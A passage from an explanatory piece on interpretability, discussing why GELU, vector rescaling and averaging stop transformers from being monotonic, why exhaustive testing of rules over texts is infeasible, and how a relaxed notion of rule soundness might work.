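Other parts of a transformer cause further problems. Many language models use an activation function called GELU, which falls slightly before it rises, so a larger input can give a smaller output. Morris and colleagues list both GELU and averaging as open problems for their 2024 method. Transformers also rescale vectors, which is not monotonic either, because increasing one entry can reduce the others. Theorems about which languages idealised transformers can recognise do not solve these problems, because they do not provide rules for a particular trained model.

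Without monotonicity, there is no general reason to expect a few small tests to show whether a rule holds for all inputs, and testing every input is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts.

A weaker guarantee might be more realistic, and Morris and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition of soundness. One option would be to limit how many facts may be added to a rule's conditions. With weights of 1.5 for jazz and −0.001 for metal, the rule for jazz fans holds for everyone with up to 500 metal records. The equivalent for a language model would be a rule that still holds after any k words are inserted, but we would still need a way to check this without trying every insertion.
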